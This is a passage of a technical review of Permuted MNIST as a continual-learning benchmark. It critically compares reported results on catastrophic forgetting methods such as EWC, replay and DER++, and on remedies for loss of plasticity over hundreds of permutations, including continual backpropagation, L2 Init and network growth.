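Adagrad may have succeeded simply because it slows the learning of every weight as the sequence goes on, whether or not that weight mattered to an earlier task. It divides each weight's updates by the square root of a sum of squared gradients, and that sum can only grow. Hsu and colleagues did not separate this general slowing from the protection of particular weights.

Either way, the result weakens Permuted MNIST as evidence for a method. EWC, which used Adam in these experiments, scored 17 points higher than Adam alone but one point lower than Adagrad. If a paper reported only the comparison with Adam, the gain would seem to support EWC's theory of which weights matter, even though Adagrad gives about the same accuracy with no tuned penalty and no information about when tasks change. The equal penalty is a more direct comparison because it differs from EWC only in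 ignoring importance, and it scored 91.1 against EWC's 91.0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found an equal penalty much worse than EWC, but they tested it on three permutations.

Hsu and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that synaptic intelligence and online EWC are significantly better than Adagrad only in class-incremental learning. In the domain-incremental setting, synaptic intelligence scored two points higher than Adagrad, with a reported spread of about half a point for each method, so the advantage is small but probably real. They also never combined a weight-protecting method with Adagrad, so we don't know whether the combination would do better than either alone.

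Other small choices in the baseline also matter. Hsu and colleagues report that ordinary training did much better when the output heads started from random weights than when they started from zero, the setting Zenke and colleagues used. The two studies used the same network size and nearly the same amount of training, but EWC averaged 91.0 per cent in one and 94.3 in the other, a larger gap than most of those between weight-protecting methods within either study. In class-incremental learning, the two scores for synaptic intelligence are 58.5 and 29.3 per cent. One known difference is that Hsu and colleagues rescaled the pixel values. The two groups also tuned the penalties separately.

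### Knowing the number of classes in advance

The images contain plenty of clues to which permutation was used. The blank border alone leaves 240 inputs dark in every image of a task, and each permutation puts them in different places. In class-incremental learning, simple replay scored 96.3 per cent, slightly higher than in the domain-incremental setting, although the network also had to identify the permutation. EWC's much lower score of 26.3 per cent therefore does not mean that the 100 classes are hard to tell apart.

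As on single-headed Split MNIST, the difficulty comes from learning the classes at different times. Van de Ven and colleagues argued in 2022 that weight protection provides no way to compare classes that never appear together, whereas replay puts them in the same batch. In the experiments of van de Ven and Tolias, replay with only one stored image per class beat every weight-protecting method, but even 50,000 stored images gave lower accuracy than the best form of generative replay.

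Hsu and colleagues then changed one detail of the output layer. In their standard version, the researcher adds ten outputs whenever a new permutation arrives. In the alternative, the network has all 100 outputs from the start, and the loss covers all of them during every task:

| Method | Outputs added as classes arrive | All 100 outputs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 14.0% | 42.3% |
| Adagrad | 29.1% | 79.5% |
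| EWC | 26.3% | 92.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 58.5% | 79.4% |
| Simple replay | 96.3% | 96.2% |

Hsu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training all the outputs from the beginning of the sequence. While the network trains on the first permutation, the loss lowers the scores of the 90 outputs reserved for later permutations. Those outputs therefore already give low scores to images of the first permutation when training on their own permutations begins. Outputs added later have not had this training.

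Suppose the correct output for an old image has a score of 5, and learning the second permutation happens to raise a new output's score on that image by 6. If the new output's score started at −8, it ends at −2 and the network still classifies the image correctly, but if it started at 0, it ends at 6 and the network gets the image wrong.

The same change did not help EWC on Split MNIST, where EWC scored 19.8 per cent with or without it. This is probably because new digits share many features with old ones. Training the network to raise its output for 3 on images of a 3 also raises that output on images of a 1, so the output for 1 soon loses its head start. Permuted tasks share far fewer features, so this side effect is smaller. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

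The output layer also changed the ranking. Synaptic intelligence beat EWC by 32 points in the standard version and lost to it by 13 in the other. Having all the outputs from the start reveals how many permutations will come, which would be unknown in an open-ended stream of tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues found little difference between similar options in their 2022 experiments, but their main comparisons used split datasets, where Hsu and colleagues had also found little difference.

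### Whether permuting gives easier tasks than splitting

Hsu and colleagues concluded that permuting creates "simpler scenarios" than splitting. They based this on six baselines (the three optimisers, the equal penalty, and replay with uncompressed or compressed images), which generally scored as well or better on permutations despite more tasks and classes. The pattern is clear in only one of the three settings, domain-incremental learning, where the four baselines without stored images scored 19 to 34 points higher on permutations. With task labels, none of the six scored higher on permutations, and in class-incremental learning three did.

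Comparing raw accuracies is misleading here because the tests have different minimum scores. A network that classifies only its latest task correctly scores about 20 per cent on class-incremental Split MNIST, which has five tasks, and about 10 per cent on ten permutations. The network trained with Adam scored 19.7 per cent on the split digits, so it had completely forgotten the earlier tasks, but its 14.0 per cent on the permutations shows that it had kept a little. Adjusting for the different minimums makes the claim more plausible in the class-incremental setting.

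But the networks had hidden layers of 1,000 units for permutations and 400 for split digits, and wider networks tend to forget less. Training on permutations lasted ten passes instead of four, at a tenth of the learning rate. Each permuted task also has five times as many images, and the replay memory held about 4,000 images instead of 1,100. Some of these differences favour permutations and others may not, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shuffle.

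Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic forgetting*, made a better-controlled comparison. They trained each network on just two tasks and, for fully connected networks, searched the same range of sizes for every pair of tasks. The pairs were two permutations, eight different divisions of the digits into five and five, and three divisions into nine and one. After training on the second task, they measured accuracy on the test images of both tasks together.

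They did this in two ways. In the "prescient" version, they chose the network size, learning rates and stopping point that gave the best combined accuracy, as earlier researchers had done. In the "realistic" version, they chose the network by its accuracy on the first task alone, and stopped the second stage of training according to accuracy on the second task alone. The table shows the range across the different divisions, in per cent:

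| Tasks | Method | Prescient | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permutations | Plain network | 97 | 97 |
| Two permutations | EWC | 100 | 99 |
| Five digits, then five | Plain network | 58–69 | 47–50 |
| Five digits, then five | EWC | 89–94 | 48–62 |
| Nine digits, then one | Plain network | 86–87 | 10–23 |
| Nine digits, then one | EWC | 100 | 82–97 |

All six kinds of network Pfülb and colleagues tried, including convolutional ones, reached at least 95 per cent accuracy on the two permutations under both procedures. On the five-and-five divisions, where complete forgetting gives about 50 per cent, EWC fell from a mean of 92 per cent to 55 under the realistic procedure. They concluded that "almost any DNN model in almost any topology" can solve Permuted MNIST, and that researchers should revisit every conclusion drawn from it.

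That claim is too strong for longer sequences, since the score of plain training with Adam dropped to between 74 and 79 per cent over ten permutations. But for two permutations, a good score is almost no evidence of a method's quality. Their exact figures are also somewhat doubtful, because networks of this kind usually score below 100 per cent on MNIST even when trained on all the data at once.

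### Tuning on the tasks used for scoring

Almost every score in this literature comes from tuning that uses knowledge of later tasks. A researcher runs the whole sequence many times with different penalty strengths and reports the result for the strength with the best average accuracy. A real continual learner meets its tasks only once, so it cannot start again with a better penalty.

Van de Ven and Tolias object that tuning settings on data from every task breaks the rules of continual learning, even if the validation images are held out separately. They still tuned their own methods this way, to give the competitors of generative replay the best possible chance. They openly used the test images for the search, then did 20 new runs with the chosen settings. Pfülb and colleagues were stricter, but in their published procedure they still picked the learning rate for the second task by accuracy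 on both tasks. This advantage makes EWC's collapse on the split digits more striking.

The range of hyperparameters searched can determine whether a method appears to work at all. Several earlier papers had reported that EWC did poorly on Split MNIST even with task labels. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6 per cent accuracy by trying penalties several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They explain that telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients nearly vanish by the end of a task, so the Fisher values are tiny and need a huge multiplier.

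Hsu and colleagues measured the cost of a bad choice on a much longer sequence, with no permutations in it. They took all 156 classes from five collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters, photographs of house numbers and the colour photographs of CIFAR-100) and paired them into 78 two-class tasks with task labels. Average accuracy at the end, where guessing gives 50 per cent, was:

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
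|---|---|---|
| Adam | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Adagrad, untuned | 77.9% | 73.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence, worst to best penalty | 66.3–80.5% | 51.9–78.0% |
| Online EWC, worst to best penalty | 61.1–82.1% | 54.6–79.6% |

Both methods beat Adagrad by about three to six points with the best penalty but fell well behind it with the worst. In the convolutional network, the worst penalty also left them behind Adam with no protection. Accuracy kept falling as tasks accumulated, which led Hsu and colleagues to question whether weight protection solves forgetting. But they give no score for joint training on this sequence, so some of the fall may reflect harder images.

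### Scores since 2020

By 2022, according to van de Ven and colleagues, researchers no longer used Permuted MNIST often, as they considered it "too artificial". Recent work that still uses it tends to follow a harder version from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020). This version is domain-incremental and has 20 permutations. The paper used a network with only 100 units in each of two hidden layers and trained it on each image once.

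They were testing dark experience replay, which stores the network's ten output scores along with each old image. Later training then penalises any change in those scores, and a variant called DER++ also trains on the correct label:

loss = loss on new images + α × (squared change in stored scores) + β × (loss on stored labels)

The scores contain information that the label doesn't, such as how much a particular 2 looks like a 3. Buzzega and colleagues argue that these resemblances persist under every permutation, so they are worth preserving.

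Scores on this version differ widely between methods. Plain training averaged 40.7 per cent, synaptic intelligence 65.9, online EWC 75.8 and joint training 94.3. The amount of memory affected the ranking. With 200 stored images, or ten per permutation, simple replay reached 72.4 per cent, behind online EWC, while DER++, which also stores output scores, reached 83.6. With 5,120 images, simple replay reached 89.9 and DER++ 92.3, so storing the output scores mattered much less.

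*Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) uses the same setting and number of tasks, and so does *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*. The latter reserves its main comparison for split collections of colour photographs and reports permutations in a supplement. It proposes a form of replay called COLD, which keeps a running total of how much the loss on each old task has risen and gives more weight to the tasks with the largest totals. The two sets of scores, each with about 5,000 stored images, are:

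| Method | Buzzega and colleagues | *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 40.7% | 36.8% |
| EWC (online version in the first column) | 75.8% | 69.5% |
| DER++ | 92.3% | 78.7% |
| COLD | – | 91.3% |
| Simple replay | 89.9% | – |
| Joint training | 94.3% | – |

In the 2026 experiments, COLD leads DER++ by almost 13 points, with a spread of less than half a point over three runs. But DER++ scored nearly 14 points higher in 2020, in a smaller network with about the same memory, and that older score is above COLD's. The set-ups also differ in other ways, including that COLD trained for five passes per task instead of one. The 2026 paper took its DER++ implementation from published software libraries, one of them by Buzzega and colleagues, and does not explain the discrepancy. Without simple replay or joint training in the same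 experiment, we cannot tell how much of COLD's lead comes from the new method and how much from a weak DER++ result.

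## Hundreds of permutations as a test of continued learning

The scores for EWC, replay and ordinary optimisers all depend on how well a network still classifies old permutations. In long Permuted MNIST, researchers instead test whether a network can still learn its 500th task as well as its first, and they never retest the old permutations. Ten or 20 tasks are usually too few for this because, as Dohare and colleagues point out, networks often improve over the first few tasks and lose plasticity only later.

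Permutations suit this question because they are all equally hard for a new network, so any fall in accuracy must come from earlier training. Learning one permutation also helps little with the next, which lets researchers study plasticity almost in isolation.

### Eight hundred permutations, one pass each

Dohare and colleagues drew 800 random permutations and applied each to all 60,000 MNIST training images, which made 800 tasks. Within each task, the network trained on one image at a time in random order, using each image only once. It received no signal when the permutation changed. The whole sequence took 48 million weight updates.

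The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 rectified linear units and ten outputs, or about 9.6 million weights. The researchers set the weights randomly before the first task and did not reset any part of the network between tasks, including the output layer. They trained it with plain gradient descent, recorded online accuracy for each task and averaged the results over 30 runs.

Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily for the rest of the sequence. The paper shows this only as curves. The decline occurred at every step size tested (the step size, or learning rate, is the number multiplied by the gradient to get the change in a weight). A step size of 0.003 gave the best results.

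They then varied the network and the length of the tasks. They tested networks with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer across 150 permutations. The smallest networks declined most, but even the largest, with over 200 million weights, lost some plasticity. In the accompanying talk, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and Dohare say that larger networks lose plasticity more slowly.

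In the other comparison, they used 48 million images in total and changed the permutation every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images, which gave 4,800, 480 or 48 tasks. Accuracy fell across tasks in all three cases. With 1 million images per task, the network saw each image about 17 times before the permutation changed, so the decline cannot be due to too little training on each task.

Networks trained by standard methods can therefore lose the ability to learn. The paper also makes the stronger claim that deep networks end up learning no better than shallow ones, but the evidence for that comes from other tests, such as Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of photo-classification tasks.

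### Dead units, growing weights and falling rank

The network learns its 800th permutation less well than its early ones. The training rule stays the same throughout the sequence, so the decline must come from changes in the weights. Dohare and colleagues found three changes in the network that accompanied the decline.

The first was an increase in dead units. A rectified linear unit is dead if it outputs zero for every image in the task. Its gradient is then zero too, so training cannot change its incoming weights. The researchers counted dead units using a random sample of 2,000 images at the start of each task. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25 per cent of units were dead after 800 tasks.

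They add that a dead unit in the first layer stays dead forever, because pixel values are never negative. This is certain for a unit whose incoming weights and bias have all become negative. A unit that still has some positive weights could respond again if a new permutation moved ink to the pixels those weights connect to.

The average magnitude of the weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A step small enough to be safe in the steep directions then makes little progress in the shallow ones, so learning slows.

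Finally, the effective rank of the hidden layers fell. Effective rank measures how many different signals a layer really carries. To calculate it, the researchers record the output of every unit in a layer for the 2,000 images and find the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the resulting table, which measure how strongly the outputs extend in each of a set of independent directions. They divide each singular value by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and then

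effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

A layer with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4, but if the values are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is only 1.2, because nearly all the output lies in one direction. A network that starts a new permutation in this state has few distinct features to build on. Dohare and colleagues suggest that the rank keeps falling because each task ends in a low-rank solution, which becomes the starting point for the next.

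### Common training methods that help or harm

Dohare and colleagues tested five existing methods on the same 2,000-unit network:

| Method | What it does | Effect on the decline |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Shrinks every weight towards zero | Reduced |
| Shrink and Perturb | Shrinks every weight and adds random noise | Almost removed |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Worsened |
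| Online normalisation | Rescales the values inside the network | Better accuracy at first, then worse than plain training |
| Adam | Adapts the step for each weight | Severely worsened |

Dropout thus did harm over hundreds of permutations, although it had helped on both old and new tasks when Goodfellow and colleagues used two. Performance fell faster and more sharply at higher dropout probabilities. Shrink and Perturb worked well only with the right amount of noise. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity far worse, and too little had no effect.

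With Adam, about 60 per cent of the units died. One likely reason is that Adam's steps depend on two running averages that react at different speeds. With the usual settings, the average of the gradient keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each update, while the average of squared gradients, whose square root divides it, keeps 99.9 per cent. Suppose the gradients are close to zero at the end of one task and then jump to a constant high value when the permutation changes. After t updates, the step relative to its normal size is

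(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

The ratio is already 3.2 after one update and peaks at about 6.6 after 12. If both averages keep the same share, it never exceeds 1. Dohare and colleagues used equal shares of 99 per cent in their reinforcement-learning experiments, which reduced the damage. They consider Adam's failure on Permuted MNIST similar.

The number of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank do not fully explain these results. Dropout was about the same as plain training on all three measures, yet it lost more plasticity. Shrink and Perturb hardly declined, even though its effective rank was lower than that of plain training.

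### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, adds a supply of fresh random weights by resetting a few little-used units as training goes on. After the gradient step for each image, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit.
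2. It updates each unit's utility, a running estimate of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights).
3. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies this number by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, it resets the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough, and subtracts 1 from the total.

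A reset unit gets new incoming weights from the same random distribution as at the start of training. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the network's output. Its utility is then also zero, so it would be next to be replaced if the age limit didn't give it time to become useful. Its outgoing weights change first, because the gradient for the incoming weights passes through them and is zero while they are zero.

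Suppose a unit outputs 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.4. Its current contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. If the unit then dies, its utility falls to 37 per cent of its former value after 100 images and below 1 per cent after 500, so dead units soon reach the bottom of the ranking.

With 2,000 units per layer and a replacement rate of one in a million, the method resets one unit per layer every 500 images. Over one permutation, that makes 120 resets per layer, equal to 6 per cent of its units.

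Continual backpropagation showed no loss of plasticity over the sequence and had the highest accuracy of the methods compared. It left almost no dead units, stopped the weights from growing and kept the effective rank high. It worked over a wide range of replacement rates. It did better than resetting the whole network before each task would have, so the network must have carried over something useful from earlier permutations, even though the tasks have little in common.

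The method does nothing to prevent forgetting. Utility depends only on recent images, so the method is likely to reset a unit that is essential for an old permutation but barely active on the current one. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure of utility as one way to deal with this.

### Pulling weights towards their starting values

Continual backpropagation requires a utility measure, an age limit and a replacement rate. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, propose a simpler remedy, called L2 Init, that adds one term to the loss:

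loss = loss on the current task + λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

θᵢ⁰ is the random value that weight i had before any training, and λ sets how strongly the weight is pulled towards it. EWC instead pulls weights towards their values after earlier tasks. Kumar and colleagues describe their method as a form of "remembering how to learn".

The penalty pulls every weight toward its starting value, but only the weights that the current task does not need move back. If the task loss does not depend on a weight, each step of gradient descent reduces the weight's distance from its starting value by a fraction 2 × step size × λ. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the distance halves in about 3,500 steps. Unused weights gradually return to a state from which the network can learn, without an explicit reset.

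Ordinary L2 regularisation pulls weights towards zero instead. This keeps them small but can reduce the rank of the weight matrices. It can also leave a unit's incoming and outgoing weights all close to zero. Both sets then change very slowly, because the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other.

The results on Permuted MNIST depended on the optimiser. When Kumar and colleagues trained with Adam, both L2 Init and ordinary L2 regularisation prevented the decline. With plain gradient descent, L2 Init maintained plasticity but ordinary L2 did not. L2 Init also remained effective in a network four times as wide.

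The specific starting values matter too. A variant in which Kumar and colleagues drew new random targets at every step did much worse. Random targets average out to zero, so this variant amounts to a pull towards zero with added noise, much like Shrink and Perturb.

Their results also suggest that large weights do not always accompany loss of plasticity. In several tests with Adam, continual backpropagation performed well even though its average weights were "surprisingly large", whereas Dohare and colleagues, using plain gradient descent, found that it kept weights small.

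### A shorter version and what it changes

Kumar and colleagues used a much shorter test. They picked 10,000 MNIST images at random and reused them under 500 permutations, training for one pass on each permutation in batches of 16. One run took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, so it is practical to try many settings and repeat each one. Tasks of 10,000 images have since become common.

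Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, kept all 60,000 images but trained in batches of 30. The three set-ups differ in almost everything except the permutations:

| | Dohare and colleagues | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 800 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Images per permutation | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
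| Images per weight update | 1 | 30 | 16 |
| Weight updates per permutation | 60,000 | 2,000 | 625 |
| Hidden layers | 3 of 2,000 units | 3 of 100 units | 2 of 100 units |
| Main optimiser | Plain gradient descent | Plain gradient descent | Adam |

A slowdown in learning is easier to see when each task has fewer images. A hypothetical network that averages 70 per cent on the first 5,000 images of a permutation and 95 per cent on the rest has an online accuracy of 82.5 per cent if the task has 10,000 images and 92.9 per cent if it has 60,000. If the network learns more slowly later in the sequence, averaging 60 per cent on the first 5,000 images but still 95 per cent on the rest, its score falls by 5 points on the short task and by only 0.8 on the long one. Short tasks therefore make the test more sensitive to how quickly a network learns and less sensitive to the accuracy it finally reaches.

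Larger batches reduce the number of updates. With 10,000 images, a network that updates after each image gets 16 times as many updates as one that trains in batches of 16. The extra updates can help it learn the task but can also damage its plasticity, so the batch size and step size need tuning together.

The step size can also hide a loss of plasticity. For each method, Kumar and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy over the whole sequence. For plain training, this sometimes meant a small step size, with which accuracy declined little but was low throughout. A flat curve is therefore good evidence of maintained plasticity only if the accuracy is also high.

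L2 regularisation shows how much these choices matter. Dohare and colleagues found that it only partly prevented the decline. Kumar and colleagues found that it fully prevented the decline with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used plain gradient descent, but found that L2 regularisation kept accuracy mostly flat. A claim that a method maintains plasticity on Permuted MNIST is therefore incomplete without the batch size, optimiser and network.

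Researchers also differ on what counts as a loss of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues count any fall in online accuracy from task to task, provided that the tasks are equally hard. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare the network with a newly initialised one. By that standard, a network that has passed its peak but still learns better than a new one has not yet lost plasticity.

### Comparisons with tuned baselines

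Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues asked whether it is better to reset whole units or individual weights. Their method, selective weight reinitialisation, regularly uses the size of each weight multiplied by its gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. It then gives new random values to the weights whose estimates fall below a set fraction of their layer's average. When they set these weights to zero instead, accuracy still declined.

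They compared this method with continual backpropagation and with ReDo, which resets units whose activity is below a threshold. They tuned every method by grid search, which tries all combinations of a set of values, and repeated this for each of four networks. Some of the networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread and is standard in the transformers behind language models. Each result is an average over 30 runs:

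| Network | Continual backpropagation | ReDo | Resetting single weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units per layer | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| 100 units, layer normalisation | Declined | Lower accuracy than resetting weights | Stable |
| 10 units per layer | Early drop, then stable | Early drop, then stable | Stable |
| 10 units, layer normalisation | Steep decline | Steep decline | Stable |

Continual backpropagation's success in large networks therefore does not extend to every network. Resetting one unit in a layer of ten replaces a tenth of the layer, while resetting a single weight disturbs much less. The result with layer normalisation matters more in practice because many current networks use it.

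The advantage over simpler methods was less consistent. Resetting weights gave the best accuracy of all the methods in both networks with layer normalisation. Across all four networks, it matched or beat L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, in three and did worse in the other. A well-tuned L2 penalty is therefore a strong baseline on this test, and beating only plain training is weak evidence for a new method.

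A more elaborate method is NeuMoSync, which Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, compared with ten others after an extensive grid search for each. It keeps a second copy of the weights, φ, that slowly follows the trained weights θ. A small transformer, with 5 to 8 per cent of all the parameters, then sets the weights that each unit i actually uses:

wᵢ = aᵢθᵢ + bᵢφᵢ

The transformer sets aᵢ and bᵢ separately for each unit and each input image. It also sets a constant to add to the unit's output and a slope for negative inputs, which is zero in a rectified linear unit. When the slope isn't zero, the unit still passes on a gradient for negative inputs, which removes the usual cause of dead units.

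Razavi Rohani and colleagues used Permuted MNIST to measure how fast the best methods from their other tests learn new tasks and relearn old ones. They report overall gains in both speeds, but the largest improvements came on tests with random labels, so Permuted MNIST is not the main evidence for the method. On those other tests, continual backpropagation and ReDo had steady but low accuracy.

### Replay with a transformer

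*Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) uses replay to preserve plasticity rather than retention. Its network is a simplified transformer, which compares the items in its input and combines them according to how well they match. The input contains the image to classify and the 100 most recent labelled images.

They reduced each image to 49 pixels and trained on 7,000 permutations, using 150 batches of 400 images for each. After every task they measured accuracy on test images, averaged over 20 runs. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units and no stored examples lost accuracy steadily. The transformer improved over the sequence and showed no decline. It had about 70,000 parameters, compared with 8 million for the fully connected network.

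The memory holds only the latest 100 images, so after the first batch of a new task it contains nothing from earlier permutations. The transformer can therefore learn about the current permutation from its input. Shuffling the pixels preserves distances between images, so a rule such as "give the new image the label of the stored images it most resembles" works under every permutation. A network that has learned such a rule hardly needs to change its weights when the permutation changes, so it needs less plasticity. Wang and colleagues likewise conjecture that the transformer learns a procedure for learning from examples in its input, though they say they have no decisive evidence.

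The experiment does not show that replay alone solves the problem, because on Permuted MNIST Wang and colleagues changed the architecture and added the stored examples at the same time. In a simpler regression test, they gave the stored examples to a fully connected network and a recurrent one, and neither showed clear signs of learning. The transformer could also use 100 labelled images of the current task during testing, which the network it beat did not have. Wang and colleagues did not compare the transformer with continual backpropagation, L2 Init or any other earlier remedy.

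### Networks that grow

A network could also stay plastic by gaining new units. In August 2026, Kong and Sutton tested this on permuted digits and on permuted clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. They showed the network 10,000 or 40,000 images per task, one at a time, and trained it by plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001.

Their networks begin with no hidden units. After a set number of images, training pauses while the network gains one hidden unit with random weights. This unit receives the pixels and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. The first version then froze the incoming weights of older units. It lost plasticity because it had to learn each new task using features from old permutations.

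When Kong and Sutton let all the weights change, the network kept high accuracy across tasks with just one new unit per task. The accuracy of a fixed network with three hidden layers of 200 units peaked early and then declined. Yet the share of dead units in the growing network kept rising. Dead units alone therefore do not cause a loss of plasticity if the network regularly receives new units. Plasticity probably depends on the number of units that can still learn rather than their share of the total.

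Growing without limit takes a lot of computation, since every new unit connects to all the earlier ones. Kong and Sutton therefore made an "elastic" version that removes apparently dead units at the start of each task. It tests units on a random 5 per cent of the task's images, so it also removes some that are rarely active but not dead. The elastic networks kept their accuracy, had almost no dead units and settled at a nearly constant size. Adding two or three units per task instead of one improved accuracy but made the final network larger. The main patterns were the same for digits and clothing, and for both task lengths.

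Unlike continual backpropagation, the elastic network has the advantage of receiving a signal when a new task begins. In a stream that changes gradually or without warning, it would need another signal for when to remove units.

New units may also be harder to train in other kinds of network. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) describes adding units to a convolutional network while it trained on CIFAR-100. The new units were about as active as the old ones but received much weaker gradients, so they learned slowly. In small fully connected networks on Split MNIST, Lillo and Cheney found no consistent difference between growing a network and pruning a large one. Growth worked best when new units had enough time to become useful before the data changed again. The success of growing networks on permuted digits may therefore not carry over to larger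 image networks or to data that change more often.

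## What the long test leaves out

In long Permuted MNIST, every change replaces the whole pixel order at once, no old order returns, and each digit keeps its label. These choices make a fall in accuracy easy to interpret, but they also limit what we can infer about a lasting ability to learn from steady accuracy over hundreds of permutations.

### Gradual and abrupt change

Dohare and colleagues varied how often the permutation changed, but each change still replaced the whole permutation at once. Many real changes are more gradual. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, give the example of the word "sick", which gained the slang meaning "cool" while keeping its old one. They argue that tests with abrupt changes may exaggerate how much plasticity networks lose in practice.

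They smoothed the changes between tasks in three ways, usually with 50 intermediate stages. At each stage, a number α that rises from 0 to 1 sets how far the change has gone:

- For shuffled pixels, they averaged the two versions of each image, so that each input was (1 − α) × old version + α × new version. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 in the old order and 1.0 in the new one has a brightness of 0.4 a quarter of the way through.
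- For changed labels, they moved each image's target from its old label to equal probabilities for all labels, and from there to its new label.
- For any pair of tasks, they mixed the two datasets, taking a share α of the examples from the new task and the rest from the old one.

Gradual change helped most clearly on a random-label test, in which 5,120 MNIST images stay the same but each gets a new random label in every task. The network can only memorise these labels, so the score is its accuracy on the training images. Under abrupt change, an unprotected network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance level after 50 tasks. When the labels changed gradually, the same network lost only a little accuracy, starting after task 35, and did better than networks using any of the standard remedies under abrupt change. A single halfway stage between tasks reduced the decline, and 50 stages removed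 nearly all of it.

Liu and Mou tested shuffled pixels on the handwritten letters of EMNIST rather than on MNIST. Abrupt change did much less harm there, lowering test accuracy by only about 10 per cent over 100 tasks. Gradual change gave the highest final accuracy, but the standard remedies also prevented most of the decline. The study's evidence is therefore strong for random labels but much weaker for permutations.

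Their explanation treats the loss as a landscape, in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training ends at the bottom of a valley. An abrupt change may leave the weights far from any good valley in the new landscape, but if the valley moves in small steps, gradient descent can follow it. They prove this for the case where each step satisfies

new loss at θ = old loss at Wθ

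where θ stands for the weights and W is an invertible matrix close to the one that changes nothing. A new pixel order fits this form, because it has the same effect as reordering the first-layer weights. But averaging the pixels can break the proof's conditions. If the new order swaps two pixels, both have the same value at the halfway stage, and no change of weights can recover the difference between them. New random labels don't generally fit the form at all, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment with the clearest benefit.

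At the halfway stage for labels, every image has the same target, which the network can match by ignoring the image. Training at this stage may therefore also help by erasing the old labels before the network learns the new ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because mixing the two datasets involves no such stage, yet mixing worked best when a small language model had to memorise random text.

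Abrupt change doesn't always cause a loss of plasticity either. In a larger convolutional network, L2 regularisation alone kept accuracy nearly perfect on photographs with random labels. Some real changes are also abrupt, such as moving a robot to a new environment. Liu and Mou suggest smoothing these changes artificially, but this requires examples of both tasks at once, which a continual learner often doesn't have. Long Permuted MNIST is still informative about sudden, complete changes, but it is a poor guide to how quickly plasticity would decline when data drift slowly.

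### Starting again with a new network

If learning earlier permutations helps little with later ones, a learner loses little by restarting from new random weights each time the permutation changes. A method could then succeed by keeping the network able to learn, without accumulating knowledge.

An ordinary network's accuracy on its first task can serve as the baseline for later tasks, because a network reset before every task and trained with the same settings should score about the same on each one. Comparing later accuracy with this baseline shows whether earlier training helped or did more harm than good.

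Dohare and colleagues' networks rose above their first-task accuracy before they declined, so something useful carried over. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) describes a similar pattern on a test with changing labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, where a convolutional network first got better at learning new tasks and then got worse. The networks may have learned something about digits or photographs, but the early improvement could also simply mean that their weights had reached a scale from which training is faster than from the original random values.

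*Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (2024) compared its method with full resets on Permuted MNIST and two random-label tests. The method, Soft Reset, moves the weights only part of the way back to their starting values before each update:

adjusted weight = γ × current weight + (1 − γ) × starting value

A γ of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a γ of 0 returns it to its starting value. The method usually learns one γ for each layer's weights, adjusting it to improve predictions on the newest examples. On the random-label tests, γ dropped sharply whenever the task changed, although the method received no signal of the change.

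Soft Reset did better than full resets on all three tests. Its lead was larger on the random-label test with MNIST images, where each task was so short that a new network reached only about 50 per cent. L2 Init, which always pulls the weights towards their starting values, did only about as well as full resets on that test. These results suggest that keeping some of the earlier learning helps, especially when there is little time to relearn. However, Soft Reset also takes larger steps when γ is low, which may account for part of its lead.

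*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) compares resets with a method that changes the weights less drastically. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The values become more unequal during training, which weakens the gradients that pass back through the directions with small values. At the end of each task, SingularClip lowers singular values above 2 to 2 and raises those below 0.5 to 0.5. The directions don't change, so the network keeps more of what it has learned than it would after a reset.

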